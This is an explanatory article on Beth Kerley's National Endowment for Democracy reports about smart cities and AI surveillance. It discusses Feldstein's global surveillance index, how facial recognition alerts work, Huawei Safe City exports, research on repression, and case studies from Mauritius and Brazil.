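# Beth Kerley on smart cities, AI surveillance and democratic vulnerabilities

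## The two reports and their survey of AI surveillance

Beth Kerley is a senior program officer at the International Forum for Democratic Studies, the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a Washington nonprofit that supports pro-democracy groups abroad. She edited *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, which the Forum published in June 2022, and wrote the lead essay of *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*, which followed in December. Both reports cover the tools governments use to watch public places and public conversation, including networked cameras, facial recognition software, and programs that try to predict crime or scan social media. They warn that these tools endanger democracies as well as people living under autocracy, mainly where officials buy them in secret and nobody with any power checks how they are used.

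### Who wrote what, and who paid

Kerley edited the June report, *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, but the National Endowment for Democracy's page credits its three essays to other writers. Steven Feldstein, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the long opening survey, which contains the country counts that readers tend to associate with the series. Eduardo Ferreyra, of the Argentine group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, wrote about researching surveillance systems that officials prefer not to discuss. Danilo Krivokapić, of Serbia's SHARE Foundation, wrote about a campaign against Huawei cameras in Belgrade.

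Kerley makes her own argument in the December report, *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*. According to the National Endowment for Democracy's page on the report, her introductory essay comes before one by Roukaya Kasenally of the University of Mauritius on that country's Safe City project, and one by Bárbara Simão and Blenda Santos of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab on smart cities in Brazil. The two reports opened a series, "Making Tech Transparent", which grew out of workshops with researchers and campaigners and is about how the public can get a say in the technology that governments buy.

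Kerley holds a Harvard doctorate in history and was an editor at the *Journal of Democracy*, according to Tech Policy Press' profile *Beth Kerley*. She now manages the Forum's work on emerging technologies, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Emerging Technologies and Democracy* page, and has since edited more reports on AI and authoritarian government.

The US Congress funds the National Endowment for Democracy (NED). A federal statute directs that NED receive annual grants through the State Department, and Congress set aside $315 million for it for fiscal year 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*. NED describes the money as essential to its mandate (National Endowment for Democracy, 2025). It also supports democracy activists in Hong Kong, as Langfitt (2025) reported for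 NPR. Readers may fairly ask whether an organisation with this funder and these grantees would treat Chinese suppliers even-handedly.

The June report does give China more attention than any other seller, and Feldstein urges democracies to counter Beijing's efforts to write the rules for AI. But his worrying examples also include American police forces, the Israeli army and the city of Marseille. His counts come from a dataset under Carnegie's name, not NED's, and anyone can look up its sources. The funding seems to me too weak a reason to distrust the counts. It is a better reason to check any inference that, because a Chinese company sold a system, China controls how it is used.

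NED also does not simply speak for whichever administration is in office. The Trump administration began withholding NED's money in January 2025, and in May the White House budget office proposed ending the funding, according to the court opinion on FindLaw. NED sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to stop blocking that year's funds. The case was still open as of late October 2026, according to the Clearinghouse.

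### Smart cities, Safe Cities and data fusion

A smart city is a municipal project that uses sensors, networks and data analysis to run or automate city services. The term has no agreed definition, and the National Endowment for Democracy applies it to technologies as varied as free public Wi-Fi, traffic sensors and facial recognition cameras. A Safe City is a smart city focused on security, notably sold by the Chinese company Huawei. It consists of street cameras, recognition software and a command centre where police watch the feeds.

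The boundary between the two depends partly on what a city does with its data. Data fusion means joining data from separate sources to track people or predict their behaviour. A camera that counts cars, a phone network that logs nearby handsets and an electricity meter that records when somebody is at home each reveal little. Joined under one name and address, their records come close to a full account of a person's daily routine. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein treats data fusion as a capability that China is actively building, and cites Xinjiang, where the authorities combine biometric surveillance with social media monitoring, as the extreme case.

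### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored images. The live version works on a video feed as people walk past and runs in four steps.

1. The software detects a face in the frame and isolates it from the background.
2. It converts the face into a template, which the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines as a digital representation of the face's features. The later searching uses these templates and not the pictures.
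3. It compares the template with those of the people on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score.
4. If a score passes a threshold that the police have set, the software raises an alert, as the British campaign group Big Brother Watch explains.

According to the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, an officer in Britain then compares the two images and decides whether they match, and the system deletes the biometric data of everybody not on the list. British policy requires both precautions, but the four steps work without them, so a less scrupulous operator could store every template with the time and place. Police can also run the software on old recordings, which makes any archive of footage searchable by face.

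A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also more strangers who resemble them. London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of about 16,800 people for its deployments in early January 2026, according to its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

Even a low error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts if the crowd is large and few wanted people are in it. Suppose police scan 100,000 people at a festival, ten of whom are on the watchlist. The software correctly flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everybody else. That gives nine correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten alerts are wrong.

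Real systems can have false alert rates far below 0.1 percent. BBC News reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that the Metropolitan Police put its rate at 0.0003 percent of more than three million faces, or around ten people. Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. With only ten cases, it is hard to tell either way.

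Even at these low error rates, every alert is false if no wanted people pass the cameras. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

### Feldstein's count

In 2019, Feldstein first tried to count the governments that have this sort of equipment, using an index covering 176 countries. He found AI surveillance in at least 75 of them, including 64 with facial recognition and 56 with smart city systems, according to Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought*.

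The June 2022 essay draws on an updated version of the index, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022). Feldstein used open-source content analysis, searching publicly available material for evidence that a government had acquired a system. The index covers 179 countries and finds such evidence for 97. It finds facial recognition in public places in 78 countries, smart policing (software that analyses data to predict crime or guide patrols and investigations) in 69, smart city or Safe City platforms in 64 and social media surveillance in 38. Many countries have more than one kind. The index excludes cameras in private spaces such as malls, and automated gates at airport borders.

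Of the 97 countries, 52 were democracies. This figure matters to the series because it shows that AI surveillance is not confined to China and its imitators. Feldstein concludes that slightly more democratic governments than authoritarian ones have the tools. Comparing rates requires the total number of each, which is available from V-Dem, the research project at the University of Gothenburg whose classification he used. For 2021, *Democracy Report 2022* (Boese, Alizada and colleagues 2022) counts 89 democracies (34 liberal and 55 electoral) and 90 autocracies (60 electoral and 30 closed). An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall well short of free and fair; in a closed one, a person or group rules largely unconstrained. By these totals, 58 percent of democracies and 50 percent of autocracies have AI surveillance.

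Those eight points are weak evidence. Boese and colleagues warn that 20 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that their classification is uncertain, and the two groups differ by only seven countries. The count also relies on public material, which is easier to find where journalists can investigate and governments publish contracts, so it probably misses more systems in closed autocracies than in Sweden. Despite both problems, the weaker claim that such tools were common under every type of government by 2022 still holds, and it is enough for the reports' argument.

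The index records only whether a country is known to use AI surveillance, so a country with one pilot project counts the same as a country with cameras on every corner. Feldstein states that the index does not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses, so being among the 97 countries does not mean that a country misuses the technology. The rise from 75 countries to 97 could reflect better reporting as well as more buying.

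Feldstein acknowledges how little anyone knew about whether the systems achieved anything. In Lahore, Pakistan, the government installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the following years. This is weak evidence, since nobody can say how crime would have changed without the cameras. People he spoke to in the Philippines described the government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". He also quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent".

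These figures are now dated. Feldstein last updated the index in March 2022, and no comparable worldwide count from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced it. In October 2026 the London-based group Privacy International, in its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, found governments using technology to erode human rights in both democratic and authoritarian settings. This fits Feldstein's picture, but the evidence consists of documented cases rather than a count of countries. Much of the change since 2022 has been in how intensively countries use AI surveillance, which an index that counts each country once would miss. In England, for example, more and more police forces are adopting live facial recognition, and the government is putting £115 million into a national centre for AI in policing, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing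 rapidly*.

### The swing states

Feldstein is most concerned about what he calls swing states, a middle group of partly open political systems whose democratic checks are weak or missing. He singles them out because he thinks abuse is more likely there and because civil society still has room to object.

To draw up the list, he took every country whose 2021 score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, lay between Serbia's 0.342 and Jamaica's 0.81. He then removed small island states, states with fewer than two million people, and eight places with clear authoritarian traits or recent turmoil, such as Myanmar and Mali. The remaining 67 countries vary widely. V-Dem classed 38 as democracies, including Israel and Botswana as liberal democracies, and the other 29 as electoral autocracies, including Iraq and Angola. Montenegro, with little more than 600,000 people, is on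 the list despite the population cutoff.

Of the 67 swing states, 44 had AI surveillance.

| Group | Countries | With known AI surveillance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 89 | 52 | 58% |
| Autocracies | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| All countries in the index | 179 | 97 | 54% |
| Swing states (drawn from both camps) | 67 | 44 | 66% |

Two in three is a higher share than for either camp as a whole. But some of the difference must come from the selection rule, since Feldstein dropped the small states with the least reason to buy a city-wide camera network.

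The appendix to the essay lists Brazil and Serbia as swing states but not Mauritius or Argentina, the other two countries the series examines closely. The rule excludes Mauritius because it is a small island with under two million people. Argentina is not, so it presumably scored above Jamaica. Half of the case studies therefore come from outside the group Feldstein considered most exposed, and his swing-state figures can't serve as background for all four.

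### Who sells the equipment

Among the 67 swing states, 55 belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects and loans abroad. By itself, this is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because well over a hundred countries had joined by 2022, and membership does not show that a country bought Chinese cameras, let alone why. Feldstein cautions against overlooking domestic motives. India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya face terrorism, insurgency or large refugee flows, and he finds it logical that they would invest in surveillance. Some governments buy surveillance technology because a rival has done so.

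The direct evidence on Chinese suppliers is stronger. Feldstein cites an estimate that Hikvision and Dahua together made nearly 40 percent of the world's surveillance cameras, though that figure includes many cameras used without recognition software. Chinese surveillance technology was in use in more than 80 countries, and state subsidies help keep its prices low.

Western and Japanese companies also sell widely, including to autocracies. Pakistan bought an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic from the Canadian firm Sandvine. European and American vendors exported AI surveillance tools to China, including to an entity in Xinjiang. Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build Safe Cities, while Google and Microsoft ran its cloud servers, Britain's BAE supplied mass surveillance systems and Japan's NEC provided facial recognition cameras. Feldstein thinks governments mix suppliers deliberately,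 since most of them, especially rich ones, avoid depending on any single country or company. Marseille bought thousands of its cameras from the Chinese company ZTE, although it is in a liberal democracy and had plenty of other sellers to choose from.

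## Kerley's argument about how smart cities can weaken democracy

In her December 2022 essay for the National Endowment for Democracy, Kerley argues that smart cities extend a familiar problem with the internet to streets, homes and public services. People once expected digital tools to draw citizens into politics, but governments have learned to use them to manipulate and control citizens. She sees danger in the authoritarian companies and states behind many smart city projects, in the secretive way officials buy the equipment, and in the surveillance it makes possible. Weak courts, parliaments and regulators make each of these dangers worse.

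### Vendors, contracts and cameras

China has exported smart city technology to more than a hundred countries. Huawei's Safe Cities have spread particularly in countries that Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, classes as "Not Free" or "Partly Free". Kerley asks whether China's methods of social control come with the equipment. She accepts that the systems may work differently without Chinese institutions around them, but she thinks the sales could still do harm. Beijing might gain secret access to the buyer's data, or use data it had obtained legally to improve its propaganda. A country that depended on Chinese infrastructure would be open to Chinese pressure. Chinese technicians might also help a government spy on its opponents. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei staff had done this in Uganda and Zambia.

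*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) describes both cases in detail. In 2018 Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of the president. Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them intercept his encrypted messages and track his location. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped the security forces intercept journalists' messages. However, both cases involved phones and did not require street cameras.

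Kerley's criticism of procurement, or how a public body chooses, contracts and pays a supplier, also applies to deals with vendors from democracies. Officials often won't disclose contracts, and some high-level deals with Chinese companies bypass the usual purchasing rules. Officials may also skip public consultation and the human rights impact assessment, a study of whose rights a system may harm and how to prevent that. The city may then get whatever the vendor's package includes. Most of her examples come from the essays on Mauritius and Brazil in the same report.

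Her example from a democracy is Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a district with heated streets and cameras running image analysis software. Kerley quotes Bianca Wylie, a Canadian critic of the plan, who called such projects "the outsourcing of public governance to a for-profit actor". Sidewalk Labs cancelled the project in May 2020, amid money troubles and a lawsuit over "data surveillance". Kerley offers this as a case of democratic pushback. It may have been, but it is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the money troubles. And since the company never built the district, the case can't show how the cameras would have affected anyone's freedom.

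Cities usually justify buying facial recognition as a way to fight crime, but Kerley points out that projects in education or internet access also give governments and vendors large amounts of personal data. Data protection laws may do little to protect people if they contain broad exemptions for national security.

### Why joined data is worse

Kerley thinks a smart city poses a greater danger than its separate projects added together. She takes an example from Samantha Hoffman, who studies how the Chinese state uses technology. A smart electricity meter gives more accurate readings, which benefits both the utility and its customers, but police can use the same readings to look for "abnormal" behaviour that might point to an "illegal" gathering.

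Suppose one flat uses far more electricity than usual every Thursday evening. The meter data can't show whether the residents are holding a prayer meeting or running a tumble dryer. Phone records that place a dozen handsets at the address probably can, and a camera at the entrance can identify the visitors.

Officials who examine each project separately can therefore miss much of the danger. Ten databases can be joined in 45 pairs, and officials might complete ten separate impact assessments without considering any of those pairs. The official who approves the meters also can't know which cameras the city will buy five years later.

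Kerley's extreme case, like Feldstein's, is Xinjiang, where a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flags people it rates as potentially dangerous. Few other governments could run anything like it. Data fusion requires systems to work together, and Feldstein lists their failure to do so among the likely reasons AI surveillance has disappointed many buyers. He also mentions a smart city project in Kenya that had barely started after thirteen years.

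### The feedback loop

Kerley fears that weak institutions and surveillance could each make the other worse. When a few people make decisions in secret, officials are more likely to ignore the risks of a vendor and have less reason to protect people's data. The government then gets a powerful tool with few limits on its use. If it uses the tool against journalists, judges or opposition politicians, it weakens the people who might have restrained it and faces even less resistance to its next purchase.

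Kerley's evidence supports only half of this loop, the step from weak institutions to abuse. She cites Feldstein's research, which found that governments that curtail political liberties tend to abuse surveillance technology afterwards. This doesn't establish that abuse weakens institutions further, and Kerley says only that a loop "could" result.

### Data in place of public debate

Kerley's broadest claim is that officials in democracies, too, are tempted to let data replace public debate. She starts with autocrats, drawing on a 2022 article in *Foreign Affairs* by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace. Rulers can learn from elections and open debate what people want and where trouble is developing, but they can also lose power through them. AI seems to offer the information without the risk. Kerley thinks Chinese "city brains", platforms that analyse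 data from across a city, are an example. Local officials use them to decide whether to deal with a problem by improving a service or by coercion.

She finds a milder form of the same wish in democracies, drawing on Ben Green's book *The Smart Enough City*. Green describes officials who assume that everybody shares their goal, usually "efficiency", and who see their job as finding the best technology to reach it. But people often disagree about the goal. A city that times its traffic lights to keep cars moving favors drivers over people trying to cross the road, and it can't learn from sensors whether residents wanted that.

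Farrell, Newman and Wallace also expect the substitute to work badly, because the leader's beliefs influence what the system measures and how it interprets the results. The data then tend to confirm those beliefs, and errors build up until they cause unrest. Kerley adds that citizens with no say grow alienated from the institutions that govern them. Here she describes a temptation for democratic officials but offers no evidence of how often they give in to it. She also acknowledges that digital projects can create new ways for the public to take part.

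### The alleged backdoor in Lahore

Kerley overstates one factual claim. She writes that Beijing may gain access to foreign data through secret "backdoors", as "recently observed" in a Pakistani law enforcement database, but her endnote cites an August 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article about an accusation in a lawsuit.

The accuser was BES, a contractor Huawei had hired for its Safe City project in Lahore. According to Arab News' *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan*, BES said Huawei had demanded that a copy of its data-aggregation software be set up in a Chinese laboratory, with full access to the Lahore data. BES said it gave in after Huawei threatened to end the contract, withheld payments, and claimed to have the Pakistani government's approval. In its complaint, BES called the result a backdoor from China into Lahore.

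Huawei replied that there was no evidence it had ever put a backdoor in any product, according to Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan*. It had begun arbitration against BES in Islamabad in September 2018 over contract disputes, and the case was still ongoing in August 2021. No court appears to have ruled on whether the backdoor existed.

BES was in a bitter dispute over money, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make its account false. Even by that account, BES installed the software itself and Huawei said the government had agreed, so nobody discovered hidden code. Kerley should have written "alleged". Without this case, her essay has no confirmed example of China extracting data from a foreign smart city, but her points about procurement and surveillance don't depend on one.

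### Do exported systems increase repression?

Two large statistical studies have appeared since Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found so little rigorous evidence.

Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. To estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei, they modelled trends in countries that had received no Huawei projects, fitted each recipient to those trends using at least five years of data from before its deal, and projected its record forward. The estimated effect is the difference between what actually happened and the projection. They measured repression with V-Dem's expert ratings, and higher numbers here mean more repression. The estimates below are for deals worth at least $1 million.

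| Form of repression | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| Social media monitoring | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Arrests for online content | +0.21 | −0.18 |

The average autocracy scores about 2.2 points worse than the average democracy on internet filtering, so an increase of 0.40 is nearly a fifth of that gap. All four increases in autocracies are statistically significant, but none of the changes in democracies are. Other Chinese aid and arms sales had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the experts marked countries down for having close ties to China.

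Carter and Carter conclude that Huawei's technology has no effect in democracies, but their figures for social media monitoring are too uncertain to support that. The estimate for democracies is half the one for autocracies, and its margin of error runs from just below zero to above the autocratic figure. The group is also very mixed, because the study's cutoff would count most of Feldstein's swing states as democracies, alongside Canada and Germany. Within this group, Carter and Carter found that weakly constrained democracies were more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media, while the rule of law, free media and a strong civil society seemed to protect against repression. This is close to what Kerley predicted. CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives India as an example of a democracy with weakened institutions.

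But the study doesn't test smart cities directly. Communications projects accounted for about 90 percent of the money, and the data don't show which contracts included cameras. All four measures concern the internet, so the study can't detect whether a government tracks protesters in the streets.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) studies equipment closer to what Kerley had in mind. It covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, of which China sold 250 and the United States 215. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with an increase of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of buying from China that year. There was no such pattern in established democracies or in purchases from the United States.

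Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw a greater decline in the quality of their elections. Only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. These numbers are very small, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused the decline. They think a government seeking more control may both buy cameras and undermine elections. Purchases from American companies were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

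The evidence therefore gives reasonable support to the return step of Kerley's loop in autocracies, where Huawei's equipment seems to have made digital repression worse. Neither study shows surveillance technology making a working democracy undemocratic. It may do so in countries whose institutions are already failing, but a government determined to weaken those institutions has many other ways to do so.

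### Local demand and Chinese supply

Several researchers think the buyer matters more than the seller. Greitens describes both a Chinese "push" and a local "pull", and finds that high-crime countries are more likely to adopt Chinese systems. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) accepts that governments have abused Chinese-built platforms but argues that other fears about them rest on untested assumptions.

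The two statistical studies partly disagree. Carter and Carter find that Huawei's projects went mainly to populous and poorer countries and to those that already received Chinese aid, and that autocracies were no more likely to get them after controlling for other factors. Beraja and colleagues find that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy, after allowing for its trade in other advanced technology. The results probably differ because the studies counted different things. A poor country may want a cheap phone network whatever its politics, while facial recognition appeals more obviously to a nervous government.

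Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's data, but its best-known data scandal began in its own government, without prompting from a Chinese vendor. Carlos Alvarado, the elected president, gave in to the temptation Kerley describes when he quietly set up a unit in 2018 that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies. He later said the purpose was to make better policy. The country's institutions stopped him. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and Alvarado closed the unit.

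If local demand is the main cause, cities barred from buying from Huawei would often just buy similar equipment from another company. That would weaken Kerley's warnings about Chinese suppliers more than the rest of her argument, since she says that procurement from democratic vendors has similar faults.

### Do exported systems reduce crime?

Crime figures from Kenya are little better than the discouraging ones from Lahore in Feldstein's essay. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the areas its Safe City system covered. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared this claim with police statistics, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the system was installed.

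Research on ordinary cameras is more encouraging. A review of 40 years of studies found 13 percent less crime in areas with cameras, according to Security Boulevard's *China is Fueling Surveillance Technology Adoption in Latin America* (2025). Much of that evidence comes from countries such as Britain and South Korea, where police may respond faster to what they see on screen. The review suggests a Safe City could reduce crime modestly, but it can't show that facial recognition adds anything to plain cameras.

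In March 2026, Britain's Institute of Development Studies published a study of 11 African countries that had together spent about $2 billion on Chinese surveillance systems. Nigeria had spent more than $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command, reported that the researchers concluded governments used the systems mainly to watch activists and suppress opposition rather than to reduce crime. All 11 countries had bought the equipment, so the study can't establish how they would have treated activists without it.

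### The limits of AI for autocrats

Two publications from 2026 give a less gloomy account than Kerley's of what surveillance can achieve. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for predicting dissent has the same threshold problem as facial recognition. A regime must either punish more innocent people, which provokes a backlash, or miss more real opponents. Better engineering can't remove this trade-off, because serious threats are rare, citizens adapt and local officials manipulate the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between crackdowns and sudden retreats, and cite China's abrupt abandonment of its "zero covid" controls after the protests of November 2022.

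The argument is convincing about prediction, but it applies much less to tracking somebody the police have already chosen, as in Bobi Wine's case. A regime's mistakes also harm the people it wrongly detains, and fear of a system can keep people at home even if it works badly.

Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accept that AI makes repression faster and cheaper, but argue that it also helps people organise and expose corruption. They cite Hungary, where revelations about corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media helped unseat a powerful incumbent, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office. The protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media, so these two cases are weak examples of AI in particular. Feldstein and Joshi also report that the average score on their measure of digital repression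 rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in the United States and Italy as well as China and Russia.

### Kerley's view in October 2025

In *Autocrats' Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society*, published on the website Tech Policy Press, Kerley (2025) again warns about Safe Cities. She now imagines them feeding into other systems that decide who gets access to resources, so that a state could control people quickly without much human cooperation. Cities are only a small part of the article. She also discusses Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells foreign governments a version of China's internet filter, and the censorship built into popular Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek. She worries that the rush to build "sovereign AI", meaning national AI systems, will give autocrats new places to insert censorship, and that propaganda on the open internet will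 end up in the training data of models used everywhere.

She says more clearly than in 2022 that the problem can't be reduced to where a technology comes from, and cites an investigation into American companies that had long supplied building blocks for China's surveillance state. Her new examples of facial recognition are firmer than the Pakistani one. Iran openly uses it to enforce hijab rules, and Russia has used it to find men avoiding the war in Ukraine. Both countries are autocracies, so these examples add little to her argument about democracies.

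In the 2022 essay, Kerley looked to democratic institutions in general for an answer, while in the 2025 article she relies mainly on independent groups that get around censorship, monitor government technology and build their own tools. Her employer funds such groups and had spent much of that year fighting for its budget, so she had a professional interest in the conclusion. However, her examples do show people using AI to hold governments to account. Several years before ChatGPT, anticorruption activists in Peru, Brazil and Ukraine were using it to search public documents for signs that officials were enriching themselves.

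## The case studies: Mauritius, Brazil, Serbia and Argentina

The other essays in the two reports describe how four countries bought surveillance systems and who objected. Huawei supplied the cameras in Mauritius and Serbia. Brazilian cities bought mostly from Brazilian companies, and Argentine officials tended to buy foreign equipment through local suppliers. In all four countries, officials withheld basic facts about what they had bought, so the cases relate mainly to Kerley's complaint about secret procurement.

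### Mauritius

Roukaya Kasenally had few public documents to work from. For *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, a longer study published by Stanford's Hoover Institution, she interviewed members of parliament, former party officials, journalists and civil society groups. She keeps several of her sources anonymous.

By her account, Huawei approached the government in early 2015 with an unsolicited offer, though this claim comes from a single insider. The police had already been discussing an upgrade to their street cameras. AidData's *Project ID*, an entry in a database of Chinese development finance, describes the old pictures as too poor for automatic analysis, so officers had to go through footage by hand. The upgrade then grew into a national Safe City. Huawei's marketing page *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* describes the proposal as a response to the requirements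 of the police and government, which could be true whether or not they asked for it.

In late 2017 the cabinet decided that the police should hire Mauritius Telecom to run the system. Public purchases normally require competitive bids, but the procurement law exempts anything the prime minister decides is necessary for national security, and the government used that exemption. Mauritius Telecom then borrowed from the Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, and the government guaranteed the loan.

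In her Forum essay *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?*, Kasenally puts the total cost at $455 million, financed by the Chinese loan. The national auditors' figures, which appeared in L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021), are $410 million for cameras and command centres, $46 million for police radios and $9.3 million for steel poles, a total of $465.3 million before tax, or about $370 per resident. These are the fees the police owe Mauritius Telecom over twenty years, so neither total should be read as the size of the loan.

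The constitution gives the auditors access to all government accounts, but the police refused to show them the contracts, citing a confidentiality clause. The auditors also couldn't verify payments of 760 million rupees (about $25 million, by Kasenally's conversion) because the supporting documents were missing.

The plan was for 4,000 cameras able to recognise faces and number plates, and Kasenally reports that 2,760 were fully working by 2022. Members of parliament told her that when they asked for footage of crimes in their constituencies, the police said the cameras were broken or the images could not be accessed. The system also allegedly recorded nothing useful about the suspicious death of a ruling party agent in 2020. Kasenally finds this telling, and she may be right, but the audit suggests that the system was simply unfinished. In January 2021, long after the June 2019 deadline,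 the cameras had passed their acceptance tests at only 756 of 2,000 sites, and one of the seven local command centres was in service.

It is also unclear who holds the recordings. The government said the police held them, police officers testified at a trial that Mauritius Telecom did, and the company replied that the recordings were at a government data centre. Mauritius has one of Africa's better data protection laws, but section 44 lets the prime minister set its protections aside if the prime minister thinks national security, defence or public security requires it.

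Kasenally contrasts the quiet arrival of the cameras with the reaction to a plan to monitor online traffic. In April 2021 the communications regulator proposed sending all social media traffic through a government server, which would decrypt, re-encrypt and archive it for inspection. More than 1,500 citizens sent in comments, foreign campaign groups joined the protest, and the government shelved the idea. Only opposition members of parliament and, later, some of the press resisted the Safe City. One likely reason for the difference is that the regulator had published its proposal, while the government had announced the cameras in a budget speech and kept the contracts secret.

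The 2021 victory now looks smaller. In October 2024, shortly before an election, somebody leaked recordings of private phone calls by politicians, journalists and diplomats. Prime Minister Pravind Jugnauth's office said that AI had been used to manipulate the recordings, but journalists heard on them said they were genuine, according to CybAfriqué's *How to undo surveillance*, a newsletter on African cybersecurity. The government blocked social media, lifted the block after 24 hours, and then lost 60 of the 62 contested seats in the election.

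Mauritius's new prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, told parliament in February 2025 that he had switched off a mass surveillance system that could monitor calls, internet traffic and social media across the country. According to International IDEA's *Mauritius* (2025), he was relying on the preliminary findings of a police investigation, which alleged that the system had run without judicial oversight. CybAfriqué dates the system to 2017. If that is right, the government was already doing much the same thing in secret when the public defeated the plan it knew about.

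Ramgoolam's government has kept the cameras, which were separate from the interception system, and is expanding their use. Its first budget extended them to traffic offences, according to allAfrica's *Mauritius*. In July 2026 the transport minister, Osman Mahomed, met police and officials to plan how to use the cameras against speeding and phoning at the wheel, according to Le Mauricien's *Sur les routes*. When he was in opposition, Mahomed had asked in an interview with L'Express why the state had guaranteed Mauritius Telecom's loan and what evidence there was of competition.

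The government is also considering cameras in road underpasses and software that would detect traffic offences automatically, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026). Le Defi Media Group's *Safe City et intelligence artificielle* quotes a lawyer, Assadullah Durbarry, who thinks the Data Protection Act of 2017 no longer fits systems that analyse behaviour and help make decisions. The Act was still the main law on the subject.

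Procurement also remains in dispute. In August 2026 Dev Sunassy, a member of the party Linion Moris, asked the Financial Crimes Commission to investigate the renewal of the contract for the system's central software and servers. Le Mauricien's *FCC* reports the allegation, based on a whistleblower's account, that two companies submitted bids about 700 million rupees apart and the higher bid won. This is unproven, but if two companies did bid, the government at least held a tender this time.

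The election result fits poorly with Kerley's idea of a feedback loop between surveillance and weak institutions. By 2024 Mauritius had a secretive Safe City, a prime minister who could override the privacy law and, allegedly, mass interception of phones, yet voters still removed the government. This is only one election, though, and the leaks may have helped the opposition by letting people hear what the surveillance had collected.

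### Brazil

*Brazilian Smart Cities*, by Bárbara Simão and Blenda Santos, is based on a 2021 study of city technology projects that InternetLab carried out with two other groups, Article 19 and LAPIN. The researchers sent requests for information to public authorities, and several got no answer or an incomplete one. Almost no authorities reported doing a data protection or human rights impact assessment. Simão and Santos blame this on ignorance of the privacy laws and a general lack of interest. The essay doesn't say how many cities the researchers asked, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

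Most of the vendors were Brazilian, and cities contracted with local and foreign companies in much the same way. Many of the contracts were not public, which is the best evidence in the series that secrecy doesn't depend on the seller being Chinese. Contracts that gave a company access to personal information often lacked specific rules on its use, which could lead to a dispute over who keeps the data when the contract ends. Simão and Santos attribute some of the haste to vanity. Marketing and consultancy firms publish rankings of smart cities, and a high place brings prestige and perhaps investors.

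Brazil had unusually good written principles for smart cities. In 2019 and 2020, the Ministry of Regional Development led the drafting of a Brazilian Charter for Smart Cities, with three rounds of consultation and contributions from more than 200 civil society stakeholders. Its 163 recommendations cover subjects from urban inequality to data privacy, and include hiring suppliers committed to human rights. Simão and Santos find this openness surprising, since the federal government of the time repeatedly kept civil society out of policy councils. They suggest that German support, under a cooperation agreement on urban development, may partly explain it. But the Charter was not binding, so cities could call themselves smart without following it.

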